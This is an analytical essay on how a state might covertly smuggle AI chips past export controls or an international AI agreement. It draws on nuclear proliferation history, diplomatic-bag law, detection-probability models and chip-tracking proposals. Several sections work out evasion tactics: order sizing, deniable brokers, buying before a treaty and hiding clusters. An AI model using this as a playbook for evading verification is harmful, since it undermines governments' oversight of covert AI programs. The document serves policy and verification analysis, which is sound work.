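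Relying on secret purchases also made the Soviet Union vulnerable. Vetrov identified more than 200 officers who were collecting technology abroad. Western governments expelled or compromised about 200 officers and their sources, and the KGB's technology collection in Europe collapsed. American intelligence also used Vetrov's list of wanted goods to supply doctored ones, including computer chips that ended up in military equipment. Weiss calls this operation a great success, but he had proposed it himself and gives no measure of the damage. A covert AI program would have similar reason to worry about its chips. It could check fairly easily that they worked, but would find it much harder to show that nobody had tampered with them.

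### Pakistan's purchases and Libya's

Pakistan's centrifuge program combined stolen knowledge with parts and equipment bought commercially abroad. Its leader, A. Q. Khan, had access to classified European centrifuge designs in 1974, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. In an interview quoted by Albright, Khan said that foreign front companies bought most of what the program needed and charged commissions of 15 to 25 percent. Those rates are below the smuggling premiums on both AI chip deals that Epoch AI priced, so a patient state buyer may not have to overpay.

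Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how the same network later sold nuclear technology to other countries. Its members acted mainly for profit, and most of the companies that contributed parts or designs did not know what they were for, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). According to the Acronym Institute, Pakistani nuclear technology had been available to foreign customers for as long as fifteen years by the time the first press reports appeared in 2002.

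Libya tried to buy more than any other customer. In the 1990s, Khan sold it a plant with 6,000 centrifuges, a facility for making more of them and a design for a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, reported in 2004 that Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of an advanced type, a figure that may include spares. Libya had received two complete machines of that type and a large quantity of loose parts. It also had 20 complete machines of an older type and most of the parts for another 200. According to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

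A state with oil money and a willing supplier therefore ended up with a tiny fraction of the working centrifuges it had ordered. A government would not necessarily receive so small a share of the AI servers it paid for, because a server arrives complete and an experienced data center can put it to work, whereas a centrifuge plant needs skilled people to assemble and adjust thousands of delicate machines.

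### Whether determined states usually succeed

Hymans, a political scientist, argues that many state programs fail because governments run them badly. All seven countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those three took about 17 years. Export controls and inspections cannot fully explain the slowdown, which began about twenty years before they became strict. The later programs were mostly in countries with weak civil services, where leaders bullied their scientists and rewarded loyalty over skill.

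Iraq is the main example. In 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked how long it would take to get a first centrifuge running. The engineer in charge thought it would take two years but said one out of fear, and he was given 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test. Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Kamel also shopped on the black market so blatantly that foreign officials began to notice.

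The same case shows that a badly run program can stay hidden. Iraq concealed most of its nuclear work, and the large, well-equipped facilities that inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War shocked them. Iraq also gave up some purchases for fear of exposure. It secretly wanted a foundry to shape uranium into weapon parts, and two German companies offered it one for about $120 million. Albright reports that senior Iraqi officials rejected the offer because they thought German staff would learn what the site was for. Iraq later tried to buy the equipment piece by piece.

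Hymans's argument applies less to China. He regards the Chinese bomb project of the 1950s and 1960s as a success, at least while the Communist Party kept Mao Zedong from interfering. Chinese companies now run some of the world's largest data centers, and a covert program could borrow their engineers. The risk of mismanagement would be greater if secrecy kept those engineers out or officials demanded an impossible schedule. A government with little experience of large computing projects would be at greater risk of leaving what it acquired in unopened crates, as Libya did.

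Nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp finds in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he bases this on the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He agrees with Hymans that weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, but the two disagree, mainly about how many future programs will have that problem.

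Kemp's argument may not apply to AI chips, because it depends on how small and simple a basic centrifuge plant can be. If it did apply, controls on selling the chips would have little effect on a determined state. A passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) describes a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would cost almost 350 times as much. Even if each server drew only ten kilowatts, as an H100 server does, the cluster would need 125 megawatts before cooling.

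Few countries can make advanced AI chips. Kemp also accepts that export controls can keep better centrifuges out of reach, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports, and smuggled B300s are more like those than like basic centrifuges. The closest parallel to his argument would be a state that gave up on foreign chips and used a larger number of slower domestic ones, which China could do to some extent but most other governments could not.

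Justin Hastings, who studies smuggling networks, writes that coordinators in the Khan network who had access to state resources could avoid relying on commercial infrastructure and spread their operations over many countries, while those without it had to work where ports, business contacts and local politics suited them. *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making*, a published reply, argues that the technology involved matters more than geography. That is probably true for AI servers, since a buyer has to go wherever the few manufacturers and their resellers have stock.

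*Hybrid Networks and the Future of Proliferation* (Hastings, 2019) argues that states can no longer pursue nuclear weapons with their own resources alone. They need private firms and brokers, who can obtain and move what the state wants but also make its network more vulnerable. The Soviet bulk purchases suggest that this dependence is not new. A covert AI program would also find it hard to avoid, because the chips it would need are commercial products. *Technology, Materials, and Knowledge Transfer in Nuclear Proliferation Networks* (Hastings, Stulberg and Baxter, 2025) says that there is still no systematic understanding of how different proliferation networks are organized.

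### A few critical parts and thousands of servers

Past secret programs often bought the means to produce more at home, such as a design they could use to build thousands of machines or a machine tool that could make parts for years. Iraq, for example, planned to get foreign parts for 50 centrifuges, the equipment to make more in Iraq, and enough special materials for a few thousand. Libya also sought the means to make centrifuges, but it ordered thousands of finished ones too, which is closer to what a covert AI program would have to do.

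An AI chip cannot be multiplied in this way, so a state that wants 100,000 B300s through smuggling has to move all 100,000. The 1985 paper predicted that copying would become much harder as circuits grew to hundreds of thousands of connections, and a B300 has more than a hundred billion transistors. Even a perfect copy of its design would be of little use without a factory that could make the chip. A state could try to buy the factory's equipment instead, as the Soviet Union did, but it would then have the separate problem of hiding its own chip production.

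Housing those chips would take 12,500 servers, a large number by the standards of past secret purchases. It is five times the number of pieces of chip-making equipment that the Soviet Union obtained in about a decade, and 50 times the number of Matrix Churchill tools that inspectors found or were looking for in Iraq. The servers would all need to be similar models and arrive within a few years, because AI chips soon become outdated.

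The purchase is small by the AI industry's standards, however. At normal prices it would cost $6.9 billion, less than 2 percent of what Nvidia's data-center business would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. Cold War buyers had no lawful trade in large computers that was big enough to hide a purchase in this way. Today, several real cloud companies, each buying for many customers, could place the orders without any one of them standing out. Patient capital and long-lived fronts would help a state most here, and commercial smugglers have had only a few years to build anything similar.

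Intelligence services and state-owned fronts would probably help a state more with keeping a smuggling scheme going than with moving more chips in any one month. At the rate alleged in the Supermicro case, about 16,000 chips in three weeks, 100,000 chips would take less than five months. Commercial schemes have not been able to keep up such a rate without attracting investigators. A state that started early enough could accept slower deliveries and spread them over more companies.

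An intelligence service might save a covert program more computing power by stealing a trained AI model than it could add by smuggling chips. It would need only one copy of the model, as Soviet engineers needed only one memory tester. A government that stole a leading model would not have to train its own from scratch. It would still need chips to run and improve the model, but perhaps far fewer than 100,000.

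## How much diplomatic cover could carry

A government can send sealed packages that foreign customs officers are not allowed to open, which no commercial smuggler can do. But AI servers are heavy. In 1984, the Soviet Union declared a truck's cargo of about nine tons to be diplomatic baggage. Nine tons of servers would contain about 340 B300 chips, so 100,000 chips would take about 290 such loads. Diplomatic cover would help the people who arrange the purchases more than it would help move the servers.

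### What the Vienna Convention protects

The protections come from the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, to which the United Nations lists 193 parties. Under Article 27, a host country may not open or detain a "diplomatic bag", which can be any number of packages visibly marked as official. The bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use. A courier, who is immune from arrest, or an airline captain can carry it. Under Article 40, countries along the route must give it the same protection.

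The ban on opening a diplomatic bag applies even if its contents are unlawful. Before 1961, a host country could challenge a suspicious bag, and the sender then had to take it back or let officials of both countries inspect it. The negotiators of the 1961 treaty dropped that option after a long dispute, according to the international lawyer Eileen Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. A customs officer who opened a bag to check for smuggled servers would therefore break the treaty, even if the government that sent the bag had already broken it by packing them.

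The treaty sets no limit on the size or weight of a diplomatic bag. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (1989), a United Nations body's attempt to fill gaps in the rules, originally required the two countries to agree on a maximum. The commission removed that clause because it might have implied that a bag had no protection without such an agreement. It still advised countries to agree on limits, as many already did, and noted that embassies had long sent heavy items as ordinary cargo. Denza (2021), in *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier*, gives photocopiers and cipher machines as examples of bulky items allowed in a bag. An embassy could plausibly claim to need one or two AI servers for its work, but not a thousand.

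Article 36 would be less useful to a smuggler. It requires the host country to admit goods for an embassy's official use duty-free, but a chip smuggler needs to get goods out, and the duty exemption doesn't replace an export license. Officials normally may not inspect a diplomat's personal baggage, though they may do so in the diplomat's presence if they have serious grounds to think it contains something the host country's law forbids exporting.

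A diplomatic bag also has to travel to or from an embassy, consulate or similar mission. China has no embassy in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, so a Chinese bag would have to start in another country, after someone had bought the servers and had them delivered there.

### What a host country can still do

Officials may examine the outside of a bag to check that it is a diplomatic bag. In 1984, British authorities at London's Stansted Airport did not treat a crate as one because it had no official seals. The crate was about to be loaded onto a government plane bound for Nigeria, and inside was a former Nigerian minister whom kidnappers had drugged. The International Law Commission's draft would forbid electronic scanning but allow sniffer dogs where officials suspect drugs. Countries never turned the draft into a treaty, but Denza thinks it accurately describes what they do.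 Bags sent to and from consulates have less protection. If officials have serious reason to suspect one, they can ask the sender to open it and send it back if the sender refuses.

A host country can also expel any diplomat at any time without giving a reason, and it can require the embassy to keep its staff to a reasonable size. Either step invites retaliation, since every government has its own diplomats abroad, whom Denza calls "in a sense hostages". Fear of retaliation also discourages governments from abusing the bag. A host country might let one suspicious crate pass to avoid a quarrel, but it would have much less reason to ignore a new one every week.

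### The Soviet truck of 1984

In July 1984, a Soviet truck arrived at the Swiss border near Basel, and the men inside said the truck was a diplomatic bag and needed no inspection. Swiss officials disagreed. According to Time's *Pouch Without a Home*, they conceded that the Vienna Convention sets no maximum size for a diplomatic bag but said that in practice one almost never included cartons of more than 450 pounds. After much haggling, they let the truck go on to the Soviet mission in Geneva.

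The cargo never got past the dispute. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) reports that West German officials stopped the truck at the East German border on its way back and held it during a ten-day standoff. The Soviets agreed to an inspection at their embassy, but the officials did not open any of the 207 containers, and nobody independently checked the Soviet claim that they held radio, electrical and other routine equipment. Police then escorted the truck to the border. Its crew had driven more than 4,000 miles to take nine tons of baggage from Moscow to Geneva and back. (Time gives nine tons as the weight of the truck, in which case the cargo was lighter.)

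The Soviet Union therefore kept the contents secret but drew worldwide attention to the shipment. Such attention would endanger a covert program, because foreign intelligence services would want to know where the cargo had come from and could ask the companies that sold it. Stopping the truck also carried some risk for West Germany. Some Western diplomats in Moscow feared the Kremlin would retaliate by tightening its own rules for diplomatic transport, although they had not yet seen a Soviet reaction, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Truck reprisal feared*.

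### What North Korea used its embassies for

North Korea is the best-documented recent case of a government using its embassies to evade trade controls. The UN Panel of Experts that monitored sanctions against the country found that its diplomats still played a "key role" in prohibited programs (UN Security Council, *Note by the President of the Security Council*, 2018). Embassies and trade representatives provided logistical support for arms transfers, military technicians and intelligence operations, and acted as fronts for people and companies under sanctions. Agents ran bank accounts in Europe and Asia, and used diplomatic passports and cars with diplomatic plates to cross borders with less scrutiny.

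The North Korea analysis site 38 North has summarized several examples from the panel's earlier reports. Representatives of KOMID, North Korea's main arms dealer, obtained visas for Pakistan as economic and commercial secretaries of the North Korean embassy in Tehran, according to 38 North's *The 2016 UN Panel of Experts Report* (2016). Their visa forms did not mention KOMID. 38 North's *Paper Tigers* (2017) describes a trading firm, Kumsan, that used the Moscow embassy's address to advertise its metals business. Staff at the embassy in South Africa set up arms-related deals in Namibia and took part in the illegal wildlife trade, according to 38 North's *A Familiar Story* (2017).

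The diplomats in these examples arranged deals, lent their addresses and moved money. Coal and other bulk goods went by sea, in quantities too large for diplomatic bags. The 2018 report describes coal shipments with false papers and ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum to evade sanctions. North Korea earned nearly $200 million from prohibited commodity exports in the first nine months of 2017.

The Security Council responded with limits on the embassies themselves. Its *Resolution 2321 (2016)* called on countries to reduce the number of North Korean embassy staff. It required them to work toward limiting each embassy and each diplomat to one bank account, and to stop North Korea from using its property abroad for anything except diplomatic and consular work. It also defined the luggage of anyone entering or leaving North Korea as cargo, which an earlier resolution required countries to inspect.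 When the Council adopted that earlier resolution, Britain's representative said its inspection rules were consistent with the Vienna Convention, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. This suggests that even these sanctions did not open the diplomatic bag to inspection.

Several countries expelled North Korean ambassadors or admitted fewer diplomats in 2017, but the abuses continued. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, noted that in 2020 the panel devoted a whole section of a report to the misuse of embassy properties for the first time, with examples from Germany, Poland and Romania (FDD (2020)). China would be harder to restrain in this way because it can veto any Security Council resolution. Host countries could still expel its diplomats, but many depend on trade with China.

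### How many chips fit in a truck

Nvidia gives the packaged weight of its own eight-chip B300 server as 207.6 kilograms. That is 458 pounds, slightly more than the customary limit on a single carton that the Swiss cited. The package is about 1.07 meters high, 0.71 wide and 1.18 long, or 0.89 cubic meters. If the nine tons are metric, a truck could carry

9,000 ÷ 207.6 ≈ 43 servers, or 43 × 8 = 344 chips.

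Those servers would take up about 38 cubic meters, less than half the space in a large trailer, so weight is the limit. They would supply about 860 H100e, slightly above the threshold at which the US rule on remote access now requires a license.

Leaving out the packaging would save some weight. Using larger racks would not save much more. A rack with 72 chips also contains nine switch trays, power supplies and cooling pipes (Nvidia, 2025), and weighs roughly 1.4 tons. Taking the servers apart would save far more. The board that holds eight B200s weighs 32 kilograms, according to Nvidia, compared with 142 kilograms for its complete B200 server.

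| Hardware | Weight of each | Chips in nine tons | Loads for 10,000 chips | Loads for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip B300 server, packaged | 208 kg | 344 | 30 | 291 |
| Eight-chip B300 server, unpackaged | 168 kg | 424 | 24 | 236 |
| 72-chip rack, unpackaged | about 1,400 kg | 432 | 24 | 232 |
| Board with eight B200s, unpackaged | 32 kg | 2,248 | 5 | 45 |

The estimate in the last row is too optimistic, because bare boards need protective packaging. To work, they also need processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and cooling. A state could obtain many of those parts separately, but it would have to build and test 12,500 servers without the manufacturer's help. Even then, it would need 45 loads as heavy as the one that caused a ten-day standoff in 1984.

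Every additional load is another chance for something to go wrong. The newspaper article *Loopholes in the diplomatic bag* describes a Moroccan diplomatic "bag", actually a large crate, that fell off a forklift truck in Britain in 1980 and split open, revealing cannabis worth more than half a million pounds. If each load independently had a 1 percent chance of an accident or a serious challenge, the probability of every load getting through would be 74 percent (0.99³⁰) for 30 loads and about 5 percent for 291.

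Ordinary freight can easily handle these quantities. The 12,500 packaged servers for 100,000 chips would weigh about 2,600 tons. A large cargo plane carries about 100 tons, so moving them would take 26 flights. A forty-foot shipping container holds about 60 of the packages in two layers, so all of them would fit in 209 containers, and a large container ship carries thousands.

Commercial smuggling cases also show how many chips can move by ordinary freight before anyone stops them. The Supermicro scheme allegedly sent about 16,000 chips to China in three weeks with the help of a logistics company. If its servers each weighed as much as Nvidia's B300 model, moving that many chips by diplomatic bag in the same time would take 47 nine-ton loads, or more than two a day.

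A government could put its diplomatic shipments on its own cargo planes, which would reduce the number of trips. But foreign government aircraft need permission to land, and airport workers would see the crates. The government could also keep servers inside an embassy, which host-country police may not enter without permission. Running them there would be difficult, because each B300 server draws up to 14.5 kilowatts. A truckload of 43 would draw up to about 620 kilowatts, not counting cooling, which the local electricity company would notice.

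Diplomatic cover could make a difference to a small program. Seven truckloads could hold as many chips as INF Tech rented, which is enough to adapt a leading model but not to train one. Shipments of that size might attract little attention if they were spread over several years and embassies.

### Getting the chips in the first place

A diplomatic bag can protect servers only after someone has obtained them. Before that, Nvidia must allocate the chips, a server maker must accept the order, and a reseller must believe the buyer's account of where the servers will go. The bag also doesn't help the company that was supposed to keep the servers hide that they are gone. If the Supermicro servers had left by diplomatic bag, the defendants would still have needed the replicas they allegedly set up for inspectors.

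Immunity is more valuable to the officers who organize purchases. The host country can expel them but cannot arrest or prosecute them unless their own government waives immunity. This protection mostly applies only in the country where they are accredited and on journeys to and from their posts. It does not cover the resellers, compliance staff and company directors whose help the officers need.

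A diplomatic bag suits small items that are valuable for their weight. It could carry cash for helpers, a disk with a stolen AI model, a few network cards to repair a cluster, or a sample server for engineers to check for tampering before a larger purchase.

Public accounts of the main AI chip smuggling cases describe front companies, resellers and commercial shipments, but no use of diplomatic bags. This is only weak evidence that governments have not moved chips this way, because customs officers cannot open the bags to check. But commercial smugglers allegedly moved thousands of servers without diplomatic bags, so crossing borders does not seem to have been their main difficulty.

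## What secrecy and an international agreement would take away

A single discovery traced to the government could undo a covert program, and an international agreement might put inspectors in chip factories and data centers. Commercial smugglers face neither problem. The obvious way to avoid both is to buy the chips before the agreement takes effect.

### The odds of escaping exposure

Resale is legal in China, so a dealer there whose supplier is arrested loses a shipment and can openly look for another supplier. A covert program would risk much more, because once other governments traced a single purchase to the state, they could demand inspections, impose sanctions or start secret programs of their own.

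Let *q* be the probability that a purchase eventually leads to such an exposure. If a state makes *n* purchases and the risks are independent, the probability that it escapes exposure altogether is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If each purchase carries a 1 percent risk of detection, the state has a 37 percent chance of making 100 purchases undetected. For 1,000 purchases, the chance falls to about one in 23,000. The table applies the formula to a program to acquire 100,000 B300s.

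| Purchases | Chips in each | Chance of escaping if *q* is 1% | Chance of escaping if *q* is 0.1% | Highest *q* that leaves a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 90% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.011% |

A state might want to keep its orders small, because buying more than eight B300 servers triggers a check of the customer's premises. Buying 100,000 chips eight servers at a time would take 1,563 purchases. To have a 90 percent chance of avoiding detection throughout, the state would have to keep the risk of detection below about one in 15,000 per purchase. A purchase involving a reseller, a bank and a freight company probably could not be that safe.

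The risk of exposure continues after the last delivery, because technicians, guards and officials would all know something about the program. If the chance of exposure were 5 percent each year, the program would have a 60 percent chance of staying secret for ten years. If it also required 100 purchases, each with a 1 percent chance of exposure, the overall chance of staying secret would fall to about 22 percent.

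Other governments could try to raise these risks. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying people who reveal secret AI projects, on the model of an American program that rewards reports of financial fraud. That program pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for a whistleblower's family, and sting operations against chip owners willing to sell to a covert project. If stings were common, a state would take a risk every time it approached a new supplier, even one that had been smuggling for years.

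### Few large purchases or many small ones

The formula assumes that the risk of detection is independent for each purchase, but one state's purchases would share agents, banks and methods. Sharing can lower the overall risk. Suppose a state makes 100 purchases, and the only danger is a 1 percent chance that any given broker is an informant. If it uses 100 separate brokers, its chance of escaping detection is 37 percent, because a single informant would be enough to reveal the cheating. If it uses one broker for everything, each purchase still carries a 1 percent risk, but the state's chance of escaping rises to 99 percent.

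The single broker is the worse choice if the state could survive a partial exposure, because an informant who had handled every purchase could lead inspectors to all the chips. If the informant had handled only 1,000 chips, they could give away only those, and the government might blame an overzealous agency and keep the other 99,000.

The state would not know *q* either. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, which averages 1 percent. The chance of escaping is then 53 percent after 100 purchases and 18 percent after 1,000, whereas if *q* were known to be 1 percent, the chance after 1,000 would be almost zero. A state that happened to have safe methods could make many purchases. Other governments should therefore not conclude from the simple formula that a program with 1,000 purchases would certainly fail.

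The size of each purchase also affects its risk of detection. Suppose a state wants 100,000 chips. If a purchase of 1,000 chips has a 1 percent risk and one of 10,000 has a 10 percent risk, the choice between them hardly matters, because 100 small purchases leave a 37 percent chance of escaping detection and ten large ones leave 35 percent. With ten large purchases, that chance rises to 74 percent if each has a risk of only 3 percent, and falls to 11 percent if each has a risk of 20 percent.

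There is some evidence for each of the last two cases. Every purchase, whatever its size, needs a company, a bank account and a few people who could talk, which favors large orders. But large orders attract attention, like the $120 million one that prompted an inspection by Nvidia. My guess is that a state with a well-placed insider at a server maker would do better with a few large orders, and a state without one would do better with medium-sized ones.

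At the other extreme, a state could scatter its chips over thousands of small sites and train a model over the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, studied this possibility in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The paper starts from a proposed rule that governments must register any cluster larger than 16 H100e. Smaller sites would escape the rule, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything bigger. But technicians would have to visit every site, and evidence from one could lead inspectors to the rest.

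At 16 H100e per site, 100,000 B300s (250,000 H100e) would need about 15,600 sites. Even if each site had a 0.01 percent risk of exposure, the program would have only a 21 percent chance of escaping detection. MIRI proposes to also limit the memory at unregistered sites, which it calculates would force an evader to use five times as many sites. The chance of escaping detection would then be about 0.04 percent. A state would probably do better to hide its chips in a few large buildings, if it could disguise the buildings.

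### Deniability and control

A state could protect itself by buying through private intermediaries. The risk *q* is then the chance that someone discovers a purchase multiplied by the chance that the discovery leads back to the government. If investigators discover 25 percent of purchases, Epoch AI's median detection rate for commercial smuggling, and trace 4 percent of those to the government, *q* is 0.25 × 0.04, or 1 percent.

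Tracing purchases seems difficult, since neither the Supermicro prosecution nor the Megaspeed investigation has publicly identified a government as the buyer. But prosecutors could convict smugglers without knowing who used the chips. Investigators enforcing an agreement would care most about the user, so they would probably trace more purchases than the commercial cases suggest.

Deniability also reduces the state's control over its brokers. A broker who thinks the customer is an ordinary company cannot betray the government, but has no reason to take unusual precautions and may sell to a higher bidder. If the state tells the broker the truth, it can give instructions, but the broker could then defect or demand more money. Even if the brokers are deceived, someone who knows about the program eventually has to receive the chips.

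The most deniable method may be to buy from dealers inside China after the chips arrive. Everyone involved abroad would believe, correctly, that they were supplying the commercial market. The state would have to accept whatever models and quantities that market brought in, and the method would work only as long as the market survived.

An agreement could make denying involvement less useful to a government. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit clusters above 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, a limit that a single B300 server would exceed. If inspectors found a hidden cluster, the host government could blame a private company and perhaps avoid sanctions, but it would still have to give up the chips or openly defy the agreement.

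### What would change if governments tracked chips together

Smugglers built up their trade under conditions that an agreement would try to remove.

| Condition in the smuggling cases | What it made possible | What joint tracking would do |
|---|---|---|
| Few inspections | Owners could allegedly show inspectors replicas, or ship chips after a visit | Place inspectors and cameras in declared data centers |
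| A small enforcement budget | Large schemes allegedly ran for a year or more before anyone was arrested | Add the money and intelligence of several governments |
| Untracked resale | The trail ended after a server changed hands a few times | Register each chip from the factory to the data center |
| Willing transit countries | Firms in Southeast Asia could order servers and send them on | Bring pressure from both Washington and Beijing |
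| Legal resale in China | Dealers could advertise and hold stock | Ban sales to undeclared users |

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party finds that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the United States from making full use of China's dependence on foreign chips. The volume of commercial smuggling therefore depends partly on how little governments have done to stop it.

Registration would probably reduce the supply most. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored facility. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient today because so few companies make the processors and memory. Governments could stop production if tracking failed. However, the paper considers only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles.

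Inspectors would have to monitor the factories' waste as well as their products. MIRI suggests counting components at each stage of production and checking that factories dispose of defective parts. If managers passed off 1 percent of 10 million working chips as scrap, they would divert 100,000 chips without any smuggler having to deceive a reseller.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, which they think may be hard to detect. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centers and install cameras to make sure that none left. This would have made the alleged Supermicro scheme much harder, because replicas are more likely to fool occasional visitors than inspectors who can watch the servers all year. New chips might also report their own location, but a state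 that extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the inspection approach depends on preventing smuggling, which export controls have not achieved. Help from the receiving country would make smuggling easier to prevent, but that country might be cheating. Its police could protect the smugglers and its customs service could supply false records. Joint tracking would therefore be effective mainly outside the cheating state, at the manufacturers and in transit countries. It could still greatly reduce the supply, because the chips come from outside that state.

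Inside the cheating state, inspectors would depend heavily on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and the other three use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three could be ready soonest, but the paper rates their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A small program staffed by carefully chosen officials might escape detection by all three.

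The technical measures would also take time. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computation adopted today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They also think governments can learn only a limited amount about each other's computing without cooperation. If a treaty took effect before the equipment was ready, smugglers might face conditions similar to today's for several years.

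Transit countries could help enforce an agreement or undermine it. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could deter and detect cheating without the whole world joining. A Southeast Asian government that now has to weigh American pressure against trade with China would, in principle, face the same demand from both under an agreement. But Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that third countries have their own interests and would bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. A few exemptions could keep a smuggling route open.

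An agreement could also reduce commercial demand for smuggled chips, which now conceals state purchases. MIRI expects a strong legal market for monitored chips, and if Chinese companies could buy in that market, they would have much less reason to smuggle. An investigator who finds a diverted shipment today can reasonably suspect a commercial buyer. If few companies were still buying smuggled chips, a covert program would be a more likely explanation. Commercial smuggling would remain attractive if the United States kept its export controls alongside the agreement, since Chinese companies would still want chips they could not lawfully import.

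### How many chips might escape monitoring

In a November 2025 post on covert projects, MIRI gives a rare estimate of how many chips would escape an agreement. It expects governments to find the vast majority of existing chips and, once monitoring is in place, effectively all new ones. MIRI writes that "Nobody knows" how many chips governments would miss, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e.

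The guess includes two ways to evade the agreement. A state or company could hide AI chips before the agreement, or it could collect many gaming chips and modify them for AI. MIRI thinks the second method is very easy to detect, so hidden AI chips presumably account for most of the upper end of the guess.

The range's main weakness is that no calculation supports it. MIRI does not give the probability that the true number falls inside it, and the top is 50 times the bottom. The bottom is less than twice what INF Tech was renting and is too little to train a leading model, while the top is about three quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled to China through 2025. A treaty might work well if the true number is near the bottom but fail if it is near the top.

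The range also covers all hidden chips, while a covert program would control only some of them. But if Epoch AI's median is right, governments would have to find about a quarter of the smuggled chips to reduce the hidden total to 500,000, even if nobody had hidden any others.

Koopmanschap and Barten work from production figures instead. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave around a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

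The figure is useful but not a true upper limit, because a chip's location can be unknown even when its buyer is known. An inventory based on sales records would have counted the chips reportedly missing from Megaspeed's data centers as accounted for. The figure can also be too high, since many chips with unknown owners are probably being used for ordinary work in places that nobody has tried to hide.

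A state could use its hidden chips only if it could also hide the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find an undisguised data center with 10,000 H100e, which draws about ten megawatts and has large cooling equipment. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A program with 100,000 B300s would need 25 sites of 10,000 H100e or at least three of 100,000, and each site would add to the risk of exposure.

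### Buying before the agreement

If governments could track every new chip, a covert program would have to rely on chips it had already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement. A state that expected an agreement would have good reason to buy early, while dealers could still sell openly and resellers kept poor track of their customers.

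If a state obtained a fifth of Epoch AI's 2025 median estimate of 480,000 H100e every year for three years, it would have 288,000 H100e, equal to about 115,000 B300s. The chips would draw no power and need no cooling while unused, so the state could keep them in ordinary warehouses until it needed them.

Early buying also makes exposure less damaging. A purchase made before the treaty takes effect does not violate it, even if it breaks American export law. If a front company were exposed before the signing, the state could declare that company's chips along with its other declared chips and lose only those from its secret stock. Suppose each of 100 purchases has a 1 percent risk of exposure, and half of that risk falls before the agreement starts. The chance that no purchase is exposed afterward is then 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61 percent, compared with 37 percent if all the risk fell after the start.

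Buying chips before the deadline does not remove the risk of discovery, because old purchases leave records that can surface years later, as in the Earthmade case. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity data and intelligence. Inspectors could also ask Nvidia and its resellers about earlier sales. A state that bought just before the deadline would leave fresh evidence just as others started looking for it.

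Buying too early also has a drawback, since chips wear out and newer ones are faster. MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time but knows of no good estimates of how fast they fail. If 7 percent failed each year, a little under half would be left after ten years. Obsolescence would matter less under an agreement that also stopped other countries from building up their computing power, but a hidden stock would matter less and less if the declared stock kept growing.

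The most relevant published guess about such a stockpile comes from discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay AI much smarter than humans. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group as a nonprofit research foundation that wants to postpone such systems until 2040. A commenter under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently one of the scenario's authors, says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading developers had before the deal, assuming the state had competently diverted chips in advance.

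By that ratio, a project could have 250,000 H100e only if the leading developers had about 7.5 million. The ratio looks low compared with the smuggling estimates. The chips smuggled to China through 2025 roughly equaled one leading developer's holdings, and a thirtieth of those holdings would be only about 22,000 H100e. The guess would be right only if the program got a small share of the smuggled chips, inspectors found most of its stock, or the developers' holdings grew much faster than smuggling before the deal. Any of these could happen, but a state that began early and took over much of the commercial trade might do considerably better.

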